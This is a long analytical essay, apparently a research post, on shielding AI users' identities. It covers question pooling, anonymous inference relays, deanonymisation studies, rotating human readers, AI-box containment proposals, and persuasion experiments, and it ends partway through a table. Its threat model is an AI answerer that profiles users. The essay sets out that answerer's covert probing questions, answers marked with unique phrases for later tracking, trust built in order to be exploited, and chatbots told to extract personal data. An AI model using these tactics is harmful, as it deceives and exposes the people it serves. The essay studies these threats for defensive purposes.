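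Merging applies the idea of k-anonymity to questions. The pooler, the person or program that runs the pool, removes details from similar questions until one text fits them all.

Mixes and Crowds hide where a message came from, but not what it says. If the pharmacist's original message passed through ten honest mixes, the answerer would still read about the only night pharmacist at a wee island hospital.

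Ken Liu, a co-creator of the Open Anonymity Project, which builds anonymous access to AI models, distinguishes two kinds of messages in the browser company Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. Some are sensitive only if the provider knows who sent them. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so removing the account protects the asker. Others identify the sender by their content, such as a CV followed by an hour of therapy. The pharmacist's original message is of this second kind, while the stripped clinical question is close to the first.

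### What linked searches gave away

AOL's 2006 search logs show what can happen when a person's questions stay linked. Based on figures in World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, the logs covered three months and held about 32 queries per account.

User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. Many people could have made any one of these searches, but together they led a New York Times reporter to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. According to the Times article, quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006), she often researched her friends' illnesses, so the log also exposed something about them.

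An AI agent can now identify some people from their search histories, as the reporter did. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the AOL histories to a Gemini agent with web search. Each history contained more than 200 queries, with repeated references to the same places, jobs, institutions or interests. The researchers had first removed histories in which people identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. In one case it combined clues about a specialized profession, local institutions and particular kinds of venue, none of which would have identified the person alone.

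The researchers picked histories that looked promising, so a quarter is not a typical success rate. An account with 32 queries would give an agent much less information. But the searches were about 20 years old, and recent ones would probably be easier to match with current web pages.

Pooling tries to make the answerer work out which questions came from the same person before it can combine them to identify that person. If AOL had also removed the account numbers from its search logs, it would have published something close to one large shuffled batch. To find Thelma Arnold, the reporter would first have had to work out that the searches for landscapers, people named Arnold and a subdivision came from the same person.

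### Repeated observation

An attacker who knows who took part in each batch can identify someone by elimination. Suppose 1,000 people use a pooler that sends batches of 100 questions, each from a different person. One user keeps asking about a recognizable topic, such as giving blood thinners where no laboratory is open at night. Whenever the topic appears in a batch, that user must be among its 100 participants, so the attacker can rule out everyone who was absent.

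If the other 99 participants are a random selection each time, the expected number of other people present in all of $n$ such batches is

$$999 \times \left(\frac{99}{999}\right)^n.$$

| Batches containing the topic | Expected number of others present every time | Chance that only the target remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | None |
| 2 | 9.8 | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.97 | About 38% |
| 4 | 0.10 | About 91% |

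Larger batches slow the attack. With 500 people in each batch, the attacker needs the topic to appear ten times to cut the expected number of other people on the list to about one. Real groups are also less random than the calculation assumes. Colleagues on the same shift tend to ask questions at the same times, so they would stay on the list longer.

The attacker needs to know who took part in each batch and to recognize that the questions come from the same person. If other people occasionally ask about the topic, strict elimination could remove the target by mistake. The attacker can allow for this by comparing how often each person takes part when the topic appears and when it doesn't.

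An answerer normally has no list of who is in each batch. It might get one from a leaked login record or from someone who can see which computers contact the pooler, and a staff rota would give it a rough version. The pooler can make such lists useless by having every user's software send something to every batch. If a user has nothing to ask, the software sends a blank, which the pooler discards. Every list then includes every user, so the answerer can't rule anyone out.

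Without membership lists, an answerer that recognizes the topic across batches gets a longer profile of an unnamed person. One batch might reveal that the asker works nights, another that blood results depend on a ferry, and a third that the asker doubts a manager's judgment. The answerer can use that profile to shape its next answer and, if it can search the web, try to match it to a hospital's staff page.

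### Services that separate questions from accounts

Several large companies now run AI services designed so that they can't link a request to the user's account or network address. These services combine relays with tokens that prove someone is entitled to use the service without showing who they are. For the answerer, this is like one account shared by a very large number of people.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, explain how Apple does this for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop:

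1. The device proves to Apple that it may use the service. Apple gives it a token with a blind signature, which means that Apple signs the token without seeing its contents. Apple can later check that the token is genuine but can't tell which device received it.
2. The device exchanges proof of this token for a batch of one-time tokens, which also have blind signatures.
3. It encrypts the request, attaches a one-time token and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the device's address but can't read the request.
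4. Apple's server decrypts and answers the request without seeing the address.

This works only if Apple and the relay company don't exchange information about addresses. Apple's token system is based on Privacy Pass, which *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) describes as widely used by companies including Apple and Cloudflare.

Google's Private AI Compute also uses third-party relays and anonymous tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar design. In 2026 Meta used this design for a new Incognito Chat, which deletes conversations by default when the session ends, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. Erik Chi, Open Anonymity's other creator, says on the Brave podcast that ChatGPT's incognito mode only hides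 a chat from the user's history and leaves it tied to the account.

Deleting requests after answering them matters as much as hiding the address, because a model that has no access to earlier questions can't combine them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists this deletion as a core requirement. Dittmar and colleagues found a way to send their own requests to Apple's model and confirmed that its replies did not depend on earlier requests.

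They also found a weakness in the tokens. Apple's software computes part of each one-time token from the device's longer-lived token and a random number called a salt. Anyone who has the salt and both tokens can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. But that server runs the answerer, which shouldn't be able to link the pharmacist's questions. The model doesn't receive the tokens unless Apple's software passes them on, so the protection depends on the software behaving as Apple describes.

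Relays can leak too. The security firm NCC Group found that timing in Google's relay could unmask users under certain conditions. The Hacker News reports that Google rated the risk low because the system's many users create a lot of noise. A dishonest app would be harder to catch, because it could hide identifying information inside Privacy Pass tokens, and even an auditor with every private key in the system couldn't detect it.

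Payment can also link requests. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes that users deposit money once, then attach to each request a cryptographic proof that the deposit covers it. The provider might receive 500 paid requests without being able to link them to the depositor or to each other. Anyone who tries to spend the same credit twice reveals their secret key and can lose the deposit.

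A commenter on the proposal, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that one version would let the server link each of a user's requests to the previous one. Each request would show the server an encrypted balance that the server had signed after the previous request. The proposal now changes the balance's appearance each time. The commenter also warned that the length and timing of replies can link requests, and suggested limiting users to a few standard lengths so that more requests look alike.

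Other researchers have adapted the older anonymity systems more directly. Pham et al. (2024) designed ProxyGPT, which sends people's chatbot requests through volunteers, somewhat like Crowds. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes sending requests to an AI model through a mix network, with cover traffic to disguise when people are really using it. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) use partially blind signatures to stop a provider from linking requests to the people who sent them.

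### Linking prompts by their text

Even if a question arrives without an account or address, the answerer can compare its text with earlier questions. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on real conversations with AI models. In their scenario, people who had used a provider under their own accounts all switched to an anonymous relay. The provider kept the older conversations and tried to match the new ones to them.

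The two datasets are WildChat, which contains general conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, which contains programmers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers kept only the users' messages and removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the coding sessions. They then used a Google model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for similar conversations in the older data.

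| | Coding sessions | General conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the dataset | 146 | 25,357 |
| Median length of a user's text in one conversation | 58 words | 45 words |
| Known users correctly matched at least once | About 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| Same figure for random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

The coding result comes from only about 30 known users. Programmers probably return to the same project for weeks, so their sessions have more in common than most people's questions do. A pharmacist who keeps asking about the same ward may be easier to match than the average WildChat user, but nobody has tested this.

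The provider doesn't know which of the relay's users it has seen before. For the results in the table, the researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10% of users with no earlier conversations. Suppose 1,000 people use a relay and the provider has old conversations from 300 of them. At the WildChat rates, the attack would correctly match about 30 of the 300 and wrongly match up to 70 of the other 700. An answerer that trusted every match would often tailor its reply to the wrong person.

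The attack can also group conversations by author when all the authors are unknown. Pham and colleagues scored the groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each group contains all of one person's conversations and nobody else's. The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on the coding sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. An answerer without membership lists could use this grouping to build a profile of an unnamed asker, though at these scores many profiles would be incomplete or mix several people.

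Tools that rewrite the text barely reduced the number of people matched. One of them replaced names with placeholders and removed distinctive features such as emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. Pham and colleagues suggest such tools fail because the test counts a person as identified if the attack links even one of their conversations. If someone has 30 conversations, each with an independent 2% chance of being linked, the chance that the attack links at least one is 45%. A tool that halved the risk for each conversation would lower this only to 26%.

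*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) looks at single prompts instead. The study used 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. The median prompt was 98 characters long, shorter than the pharmacist's message. A system trained on most of each person's prompts correctly picked the author of a new one 64.2% of the time, against about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of a simpler classifier based on word choice rose from 39% when trained on 5 prompts per user to 62% with 20.

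These figures are probably too high for an ordinary asker. The true author was always on the list, so the system never had to reject a stranger. In a test that included strangers, a word-based system set to accept only 1% of them recognized 16.6% of known users' prompts. The sample also favored heavy users, who may reuse the same prompt with small changes. Pham and colleagues removed many WildChat conversations with identical openings or endings because most came from automated bots, but Patel and colleagues describe no such step.

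Running the prompts through a paraphrasing model cut identification accuracy from 64.2% to 42.9%. Replacing some adjectives and adverbs with synonyms made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that a prompt's identifying signal lies entirely in its surface wording and vanishes when a model rephrases it. But 42.9% is still more than 400 times better than chance, which suggests a prompt's subject matter remains informative. The paraphraser was also an old, small model, and a current one might hide more of the wording.

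Neither experiment used a frontier model to reason about who wrote what. Pham and colleagues tried reranking the best matches with language models, but early results were no better. In Lermen and colleagues' work on matching forum accounts, that step produced most of the gain, so a better version of the attack seems likely.

### Decoy questions

A single person can create a small pool by adding invented questions to their own. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, did this for web searches by sending random queries in the background. The search engine could still link the queries to the person, but the random ones were meant to make it harder to identify which queries reflected the person's interests.

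Random queries do little to hide a person's real searches if the search engine has kept their earlier ones. The engine can look for queries that continue old interests and discount the rest.

A language model could write far more believable decoys, but the answerer could still identify them if their subjects were chosen at random. Suppose the pharmacist's software adds nine decoys a day, each on a different subject drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and the pharmacist asks about anticoagulants three days in a row. The chance that any of the first day's decoy subjects also appears on both of the next two days is less than 1 in 1,000. The answerer can therefore assume that the recurring subject is the real one, for the same reason that elimination works on batches.

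Better decoys would need lasting interests. The software could invent a teacher with a lame horse and an accountant planning a move to Spain, then keep asking questions on their behalf for months. The answerer would see several consistent people and might not know which was real. Nine decoys for every real question would make the service about ten times as expensive. Decoys also wouldn't hide someone who mentions being "the only night pharmacist" on an island, because the question itself identifies its sender.

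### Why merging protects more than shuffling

Shuffling doesn't change the text of each message. If the pharmacist's message fits only one person in the country, it still does when it arrives in a batch of 100 or 100,000. Merging messages can remove the details that narrow it to one person.

Suppose three people send these questions to the same pooler:

- "Is it safe to omit kidney-based dose adjustment of anticoagulants in patients over 80?"
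- "Why would a doctor halve an 84-year-old's apixaban?" (Apixaban is an anticoagulant.)
- "How often should I check kidney function in older patients on blood thinners?"

The pooler could merge them into "How does kidney function affect anticoagulant treatment in patients over 80?" The answerer can't tell from this text whether a pharmacist, a nurse or a family doctor asked it. Anything it writes to exploit the pharmacist's self-doubt also goes to the other two. It also has less material for linking, because the merged question keeps none of the three people's wording.

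The merged question should contain only what the individual questions have in common. A pooler that added "including where blood results take 12 hours" to satisfy everyone would expose the pharmacist again. The group should also be varied. If all its members are newly qualified, the merged question may still reveal inexperience, the weakness of k-anonymity that the Article 29 Working Party described. The pooler also has to count people rather than questions, because otherwise someone who asks the same thing 20 times could fill a group alone.

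All three people get a less useful answer than they wanted. The answer may not mention the one drug the nurse asked about. The pharmacist gets a general explanation and has to work out that the manager's proposal is unsafe. A local model could help apply the general answer to the original question, but its mistakes could be dangerous.

Merging can also be slow. If a hospital network receives five similar questions a day and the pooler requires groups of 20, the first person in a group waits nearly four days. With groups of five, the wait falls to about 19 hours. If one such question arrives each month, a group of 20 takes 19 months to fill. A shuffled batch fills much sooner because its questions can be about anything. The pooler can store each merged answer and give it to later askers immediately, so common questions soon stop causing delays, but a pharmacist with a rare question at 3 a.m.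 would need another source of advice.

Finally, the pooler has to be trustworthy because it must read questions to merge them, whereas a relay can forward them encrypted. On the Brave podcast, Liu argues that an anonymity layer shouldn't see prompts or responses, because one that did would become a new central collection of sensitive information. A hospital network could reduce this risk by removing identifying details from each question locally and sending it to the pooler through a relay. The pooler would then read the question without learning who sent it. It could still count the people asking if each staff member received one blind-signed token per day and had to attach it to a question.

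## Rotating the people who read the answers

Rotation changes who reads an AI's answer, so the AI can't predict who the reader will be. It can help even when a question identifies its asker, because the AI has to persuade someone other than the person it profiled. The table shows three designs, which a hospital could combine.

| Design | What happens to the pharmacist's question | What the answerer loses |
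|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | A colleague at another hospital reads the answer and advises the pharmacist | The match between the person it profiled and the person it has to persuade |
| New reader each time | A different colleague reads each answer | A relationship that grows over many answers |
| Independent readers | Three colleagues judge the same answer without consulting each other | A single person whose mistake is enough |

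If one trusted colleague read every answer, the answerer's profile of the pharmacist would be of little use, but the answerer could gradually learn how to influence the colleague. Using a new reader each time prevents that, but each answer still depends on one person's judgment. All three designs fail if a reader forwards the answer word for word, because anything in it aimed at the pharmacist then reaches them unchanged.

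### Proposals for guarding a confined AI

The closest earlier proposals come from writing on how to keep a dangerous AI confined. Much of it responds to the AI box experiment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) recommends that no single person should have authority to release an AI, that a group should discuss any communication with it, and that developers should protect the operators' personal information. Turchin compares this to flying, where a second pilot can catch the first one's mistakes.

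The forum post *the ai box box* proposes that one person talk to the AI and then make a brief statement to a committee, which must agree unanimously before anyone else hears it. It also suggests rotating these people and giving them drugs that impair long-term memory, so that nobody can remember the AI's suggestions and act on them. A hospital could use the brief statement and the rotation, but not the drugs.

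*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) calls for research on how to keep a confined AI from sending forbidden messages to untrained staff, and on which less obvious risks the people near it need to be warned about. A large, changing pool of readers would be harder to train and warn.

These proposals are meant to prevent one disastrous decision, releasing the AI, whereas a hospital would use rotation for routine advice. No published experiment seems to have tested any of the three designs for that use. The case for them therefore rests on a simple probability argument and on experiments that measured how much personal information helps an AI persuade people.

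### One target among k readers

If an answer works on only one person, and each of *k* people is equally likely to read it, it reaches that person with probability 1/*k*. An answer that persuades most people is likely to work whoever reads it. The table compares invented success rates for three answers when the answerer knows who will read them and when ten people are equally likely to.

| Answer | Persuades the target | Persuades anyone else | Success with a known reader | Success with ten possible readers |
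|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one person's weakness | 60% | 0% | 60% | 6% |
| Partly tailored | 35% | 25% | 35% | 26% |
| Broadly persuasive | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Rotation would reduce the success rate of an answerer that knows about it by only 5 points, from 60% to 55%, because that answerer would send the broadly persuasive answer. If the answerer instead always aims at one person's weakness, rotation reduces its success rate from 60% to 6%.

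The same reasoning applies to any way of hiding the asker. If the answerer adapts, concealment can at most remove the gap between the best answer for a known person and the best answer for an unknown one. Experiments on personalised persuasion measure roughly this gap.

Tailoring could also backfire if someone else reads the answer. An appeal to the pharmacist's self-doubt might annoy a confident colleague and make them trust the answer less. If tailoring to the wrong person hurts the answerer as much as tailoring to the right one helps, it stops helping on average once two people are equally likely to read the answer.

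### How much targeting adds

The best-known evidence for a large gap comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes on social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

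GPT-4 with the personal facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with human opponents who didn't have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

The relevant comparison for hiding an asker is between GPT-4 with the personal facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a P value of 0.07 and an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The facts may have more than doubled the odds or had no effect, and the 150 debates in each condition were too few to tell.

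Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations by putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with personal data, or using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

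Without personalisation, opinion shifted by about 8.5 percentage points. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times as much as personalisation added.

The two studies' results differ less than their headlines suggest. The interval Salvi and colleagues now report includes a small effect like the one in the larger study. Any real difference may also be partly due to the studies' designs. In the Salvi study, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had little room for evidence that would persuade people regardless of who they were. In the British study, conversations averaged seven turns, and a model without a profile could still respond to whatever the person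 said. The British study therefore measured the effect of adding a profile to the information already available in the conversation.

Results from smaller studies are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched ones, in a series of studies with 1,788 participants. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for targeted messages over a generic one. The kind of profile may matter, since a person's fears or motives are more useful to a persuader than a list of demographic facts.

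The pharmacist's situation most resembles the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), in which an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations on everyday decisions. The experiment varied how warm the assistant was and whether it tailored its arguments to the user's context. The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its arguments was the most persuasive. If that holds for questions at work, an AI that receives only the stripped clinical question could still persuade the pharmacist to take the boss's shortcut.

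The gap could still be larger than 0.43 points. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say their earlier finding that demographic tailoring gave no advantage may be a lower bound, because more powerful models might do better. The strongest models in the British study date from May 2025 or earlier. Commercial assistants can also draw on much more than six facts. *Tailored to you* (2026) lists memory of earlier chats, custom instructions and data from other apps among their sources.

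An average can also hide a few very vulnerable people. Personalisation would add the same 0.43 points if it moved one person in 100 by 43 points and the other 99 not at all. For that one person, having a reader the answerer can't predict would matter far more than the average suggests.

Most of these experiments measured opinions, whereas the pharmacist has to decide what to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Of the eight strategies tested, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. Nobody has shown how much a profile would help an AI change a clinical decision.

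### Taking away the conversation

A separate reader may help more by ending the conversation than by hiding anyone's traits. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A reader who receives one answer and can't reply would therefore avoid roughly a third of the persuasive effect. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear persuasive benefit from interaction, so the size of this protection is uncertain.

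The effect of rotating readers also depends on who sends the next question. If the pharmacist keeps writing to the answerer, later questions can reveal how earlier advice was received, even if someone else reads every reply.

### What a new reader interrupts

The effect of a single persuasive conversation fades. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper decline. AI beat professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In its tests of attitudes, only 14% of AI's initial effect remained at the follow-up. An answerer would probably have to keep renewing its influence over someone to make it last, which is difficult if that person reads only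 one answer in 50.

Repeated contact may also create an attachment that a single answer can't. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used models that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed these models less and less but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. A reader who sees each answerer once has no time to become attached in this way. But the asker may still become attached by writing the questions, particularly if the reader passes on the answers in the AI's voice.

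Trust can build up too. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant discussed several questions with each participant and always argued for a wrong answer to the last one. When participants received feedback, an assistant with a helpful record persuaded them of the wrong answer 67% of the time, significantly more often than one with an unhelpful record. Without feedback, the record made no difference.

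Hospital staff often find out later whether advice was sound, so an answerer could give good advice for months and then exploit their trust once. Rotating the readers weakens this strategy only if each reader's trust comes from their own experience with the answerer. If the hospital tells new readers that the system has been right all year, they start with much of the trust that the answerer would otherwise have to earn.

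Research on longer exposure is still at an early stage. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that existing studies often measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure. It provides a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italians who took part in four waves, but it doesn't compare returning participants with new readers.

### Readers who are too much alike

The 1/*k* argument assumes that the answerer must aim at one individual. If the answerer aims at a trait instead, it succeeds as often as readers have that trait. Suppose ten pharmacists at one hospital take turns reading answers, and eight of them hesitate to contradict a senior doctor. The answerer has a 10% chance of guessing who will read the next answer, but an appeal to seniority will reach a reader with that trait 80% of the time.

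Readers at a small institution often share traits that are easy to infer. Many have trained in the same place, and they follow the same local rules and worry about the same shortages. Once the answerer identifies the hospital, it may be able to look up everyone on the rota. The pool of readers can also be smaller than it looks. At 3 a.m., the pharmacist who asked the question is the only reader available at the island hospital.

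A national pool is safer, because its members don't share a boss or a local dispute. They would still share a profession, which the answerer needs to know to give a useful answer. An answer that cites clinical evidence would appeal to nearly all of them. Rotation therefore offers little protection against wrong answers that sound confident and technical.

Those may be the most worrying answers. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer of two GPT-4o versions to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A reader who can check claims about blood thinners is probably a better defence against such errors than one whose identity the AI can't guess.

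### Three readers and one verdict

Independent readers can catch an answer that would mislead one person, but the benefit depends on how they combine their judgments. The table gives the chance that a bad answer is accepted if three readers are equally likely to be misled by it and their mistakes are independent.

| Chance that one reader falls for it | At least two of three do | All three do |
|---|---|---|
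| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% |

A majority vote helps only if the answer would fool fewer than half of readers. If it would fool 60% of them, a majority vote of three is worse than a single reader. Requiring all three to approve the answer is better in every row, but it also blocks good advice. If each reader wrongly rejects a sound answer 10% of the time, the group rejects 27% of sound answers.

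Real readers' mistakes are correlated. If a plausible but false claim fools everyone with the same training, three readers with that training protect the pharmacist no better than one. The hospital could choose readers with different training, such as a pharmacist, a kidney specialist and a nurse. They should record their verdicts before talking to each other, because otherwise the answerer could convince one of them, who could then persuade the rest.

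### What the pharmacist gets back

A separate reader may approve advice that doesn't suit the asker. Suppose the answer recommends a blood test before every change of dose. A pharmacist in a city hospital with an all-night laboratory would see nothing wrong with it, but the island pharmacist who asked can't get results until after the morning ferry.

The reader can safely have more of this context than the AI. The asker could send the original message to the reader and only the stripped question to the AI. But then another person learns about the ferry, the boss and the self-doubt, and in a small profession that person may know the boss. Someone asking about their marriage or health might prefer that only an AI read the details.

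The reader also has to pass something back, and there is a trade-off in how much.

- **The full text** keeps all the detail, along with any flattery or pressure aimed at the asker.
- **A summary in the reader's own words** removes most of the answerer's phrasing, but the reader might leave out an exception that matters, such as a drug that needs no adjustment.
- **A fixed verdict**, such as "safe", "unsafe" or "ask a specialist", leaves the answerer almost no way to influence the asker except by misleading the reader. It also can't explain how to object to the boss.

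A careful reader might notice manipulation that the asker would miss. For example, praise for standing alone against a manager would seem odd to a colleague who has no such dispute. This is a reason to show the reader the full answer even if the asker sees only a summary.

Finally, rotation takes staff time. If three readers each spend five minutes on an answer, a hospital network with 200 questions a day needs 50 hours of skilled work daily. The network would probably reserve independent readers for decisions that could seriously harm a patient and can wait until the readers are available. The pharmacist's question about a new dosing policy meets both conditions, but a question about tonight's dose may be too urgent to wait.

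## Follow-up questions and an answerer that probes

The measures so far assume that the answerer only infers what it can from the questions it receives. An active profiler also chooses its answers partly to learn more about the person reading them. It can be hard to distinguish from a helpful system, because good advisers also ask questions.

The leakage formula shows what the profiler gains. How likely each asker is to send a particular message now depends on the answer, $a$, that they have just read. A profiler that looks one message ahead therefore chooses the answer that maximizes

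$$V(a) = \sum_y \max_x \, p(x)\,p(y\mid x, a),$$

where $y$ is the asker's next message and $p(x)$ reflects everything the profiler already knows. With $M$ possible replies, its chance of naming the asker still rises at most $M$-fold, but it can get much closer to that limit than an observer can. Three yes-or-no replies from one of eight staff may all happen to reveal the same thing, such as the ward. A profiler that chooses the questions can make each reply halve the group, which leaves one person. For 100,000 clinicians, 17 such replies could be enough.

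### Three ways to learn from a reply

Suppose the AI receives only the stripped question about anticoagulants in patients over 80, and the pharmacist can reply to its answer.

The AI can ask for details it doesn't need. It has a good reason to ask which drug the patients take, but much less reason to ask whether anyone else is on duty. That second question sounds considerate, and a truthful reply reveals that the user is working alone, which the sanitizer had removed.

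The AI can also give an answer that different people react to differently. If it recommends a same-day blood test, a pharmacist in a city hospital has nothing to add, while the island pharmacist writes back that results won't arrive until morning. The advice is sound, so nobody could tell from reading it whether the AI was probing. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that use the web for people. Its attack inferred facts about users from how their agents behaved on probing web pages. It scored an F1 of 0.89 on 500 questions and 0.80 on 378 turns of conversation, though for some users it recovered nothing.

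Finally, the AI can mark its answer with a distinctive phrase or claim that may reappear in later questions. Suppose it mentions "the renal step-down rule", a phrase it has used with nobody else. If someone later asks from a new account whether the renal step-down rule applies to heparin, that person is probably the pharmacist or someone the pharmacist talked to. An unusual cut-off for kidney function could work just as well. The mark doesn't depend on the pharmacist's own style, and a sanitizer may leave it in, mistaking it for clinical content that the next answer needs.

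### Tagging on anonymity networks

Marking an answer resembles a tagging attack on Tor, a network that hides people's internet use by passing encrypted traffic through several relays. *Breaking and (Partially) Fixing Provably Secure Onion Routing* (2019) describes the attack as modifying a message and later recognizing it by the modification. An attacker who controls the first and last relays can use this to link a user to their activity. To be useful, the change must leave some of the original communication intact, just as a marked answer must still be good enough for the pharmacist to rely on.

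*Post Quantum Migration of Tor* (2025) explains that Tor's older encryption allowed tagging because it didn't check for tampering at each relay. In *Counter Galois Onion* (2025), a post on the Tor Project's blog, nickm announced a replacement that defends against a broader class of attackers. A hospital can't copy this kind of defence, because detecting tampering on a network depends on the message arriving exactly as the sender wrote it, and an AI's answer has no correct original to compare it with.

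### Chatbots told to draw people out

In one of the larger experiments, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (USENIX Security 2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined four sets of instructions with three open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Participants could discuss anything they liked and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

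| Chatbot's approach | Personal information obtained | Dialogues in which people expressed discomfort | Share of 40 people caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Least | Not reported | 7.5% |
| Asks directly | Most | 33.6% | 40% |
| Helps first, then asks | About the same as asking directly | 19% | 42.5% |
| Also offers sympathy and shares stories | In between | None | 10% |

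King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports a maximum increase of 12.5 times over the ordinary assistant. The sympathetic chatbot got less information, but more of it was true, so it may be the most useful to a profiler. Participants trusted it as much as the ordinary assistant, whereas one person who faced the direct approach felt "like I was being interrogated".

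Zhan and colleagues also offered 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personalized chat. Only 24% of them disclosed anything, compared with 93% and 97.5% of the people who talked to the two most effective chatbots. The people who talked to those two chatbots answered 84% to 88% of the personal questions they were asked. The study covered a single session with models that are now old and weak, and it did not use a sanitizer to filter what participants told the chatbot.

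A chatbot can also adapt its approach to the person. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 84 people in China hold nine chatbot conversations each. Some chatbots kept to one strategy, while the most successful estimated how willing and able the person was to disclose and changed strategy accordingly. Chatbots using manipulative strategies obtained the kind of information they were seeking in 61.7% of dialogues, compared with 20.2% for a chatbot with the same hidden aim but no such strategies. Participants rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. Conversations about work yielded more of this information than those about daily life, perhaps because they offer more natural reasons to ask. The researchers didn't check whether the disclosures were true.

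*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) gives the clearest comparison between observing and probing. In the experiment, 566 people each exchanged 15 messages with GPT-4 and then took a personality test. When GPT-4 acted as an ordinary assistant, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.117 with people's own scores. When it was instructed to assess their personality covertly, the correlation was 0.443. Squaring these figures suggests that the estimates accounted for roughly 1% and 20% of the variation between people, respectively. People enjoyed the covert assessment about as much as a chat with a bot that was just getting to know them. A single clinical question may therefore reveal little about personality compared with the conversation that follows.

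### Learning without trying to

An AI can draw out personal information without being told to. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users talking to an ordinary assistant over 80 sessions. Each user had 24 attributes taken from a real census record. The assistant often included a guess about the user in its reply, which the user then confirmed, corrected, declined to discuss or ignored.

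Refusing to answer did not reliably protect users' privacy. Users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. After a refusal, the model correctly identified uninsured users 41% of the time, up from 27%. Its accuracy on insured users fell from 90% to 71%, so refusing could either expose a sensitive fact or lead the model to infer a false one. A language model played the users, and real people may withhold different information. In a pilot with eight real people, participants left 80% of the assistant's guesses and statements about them uncorrected.

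### What each defence stops

| Defence | Requests for unneeded details | Answers that divide readers | Marks | A dialogue of several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question per session, no memory | Stops them | Works until a later question mentions the reaction | Does not stop them | The asker restates the problem each time |
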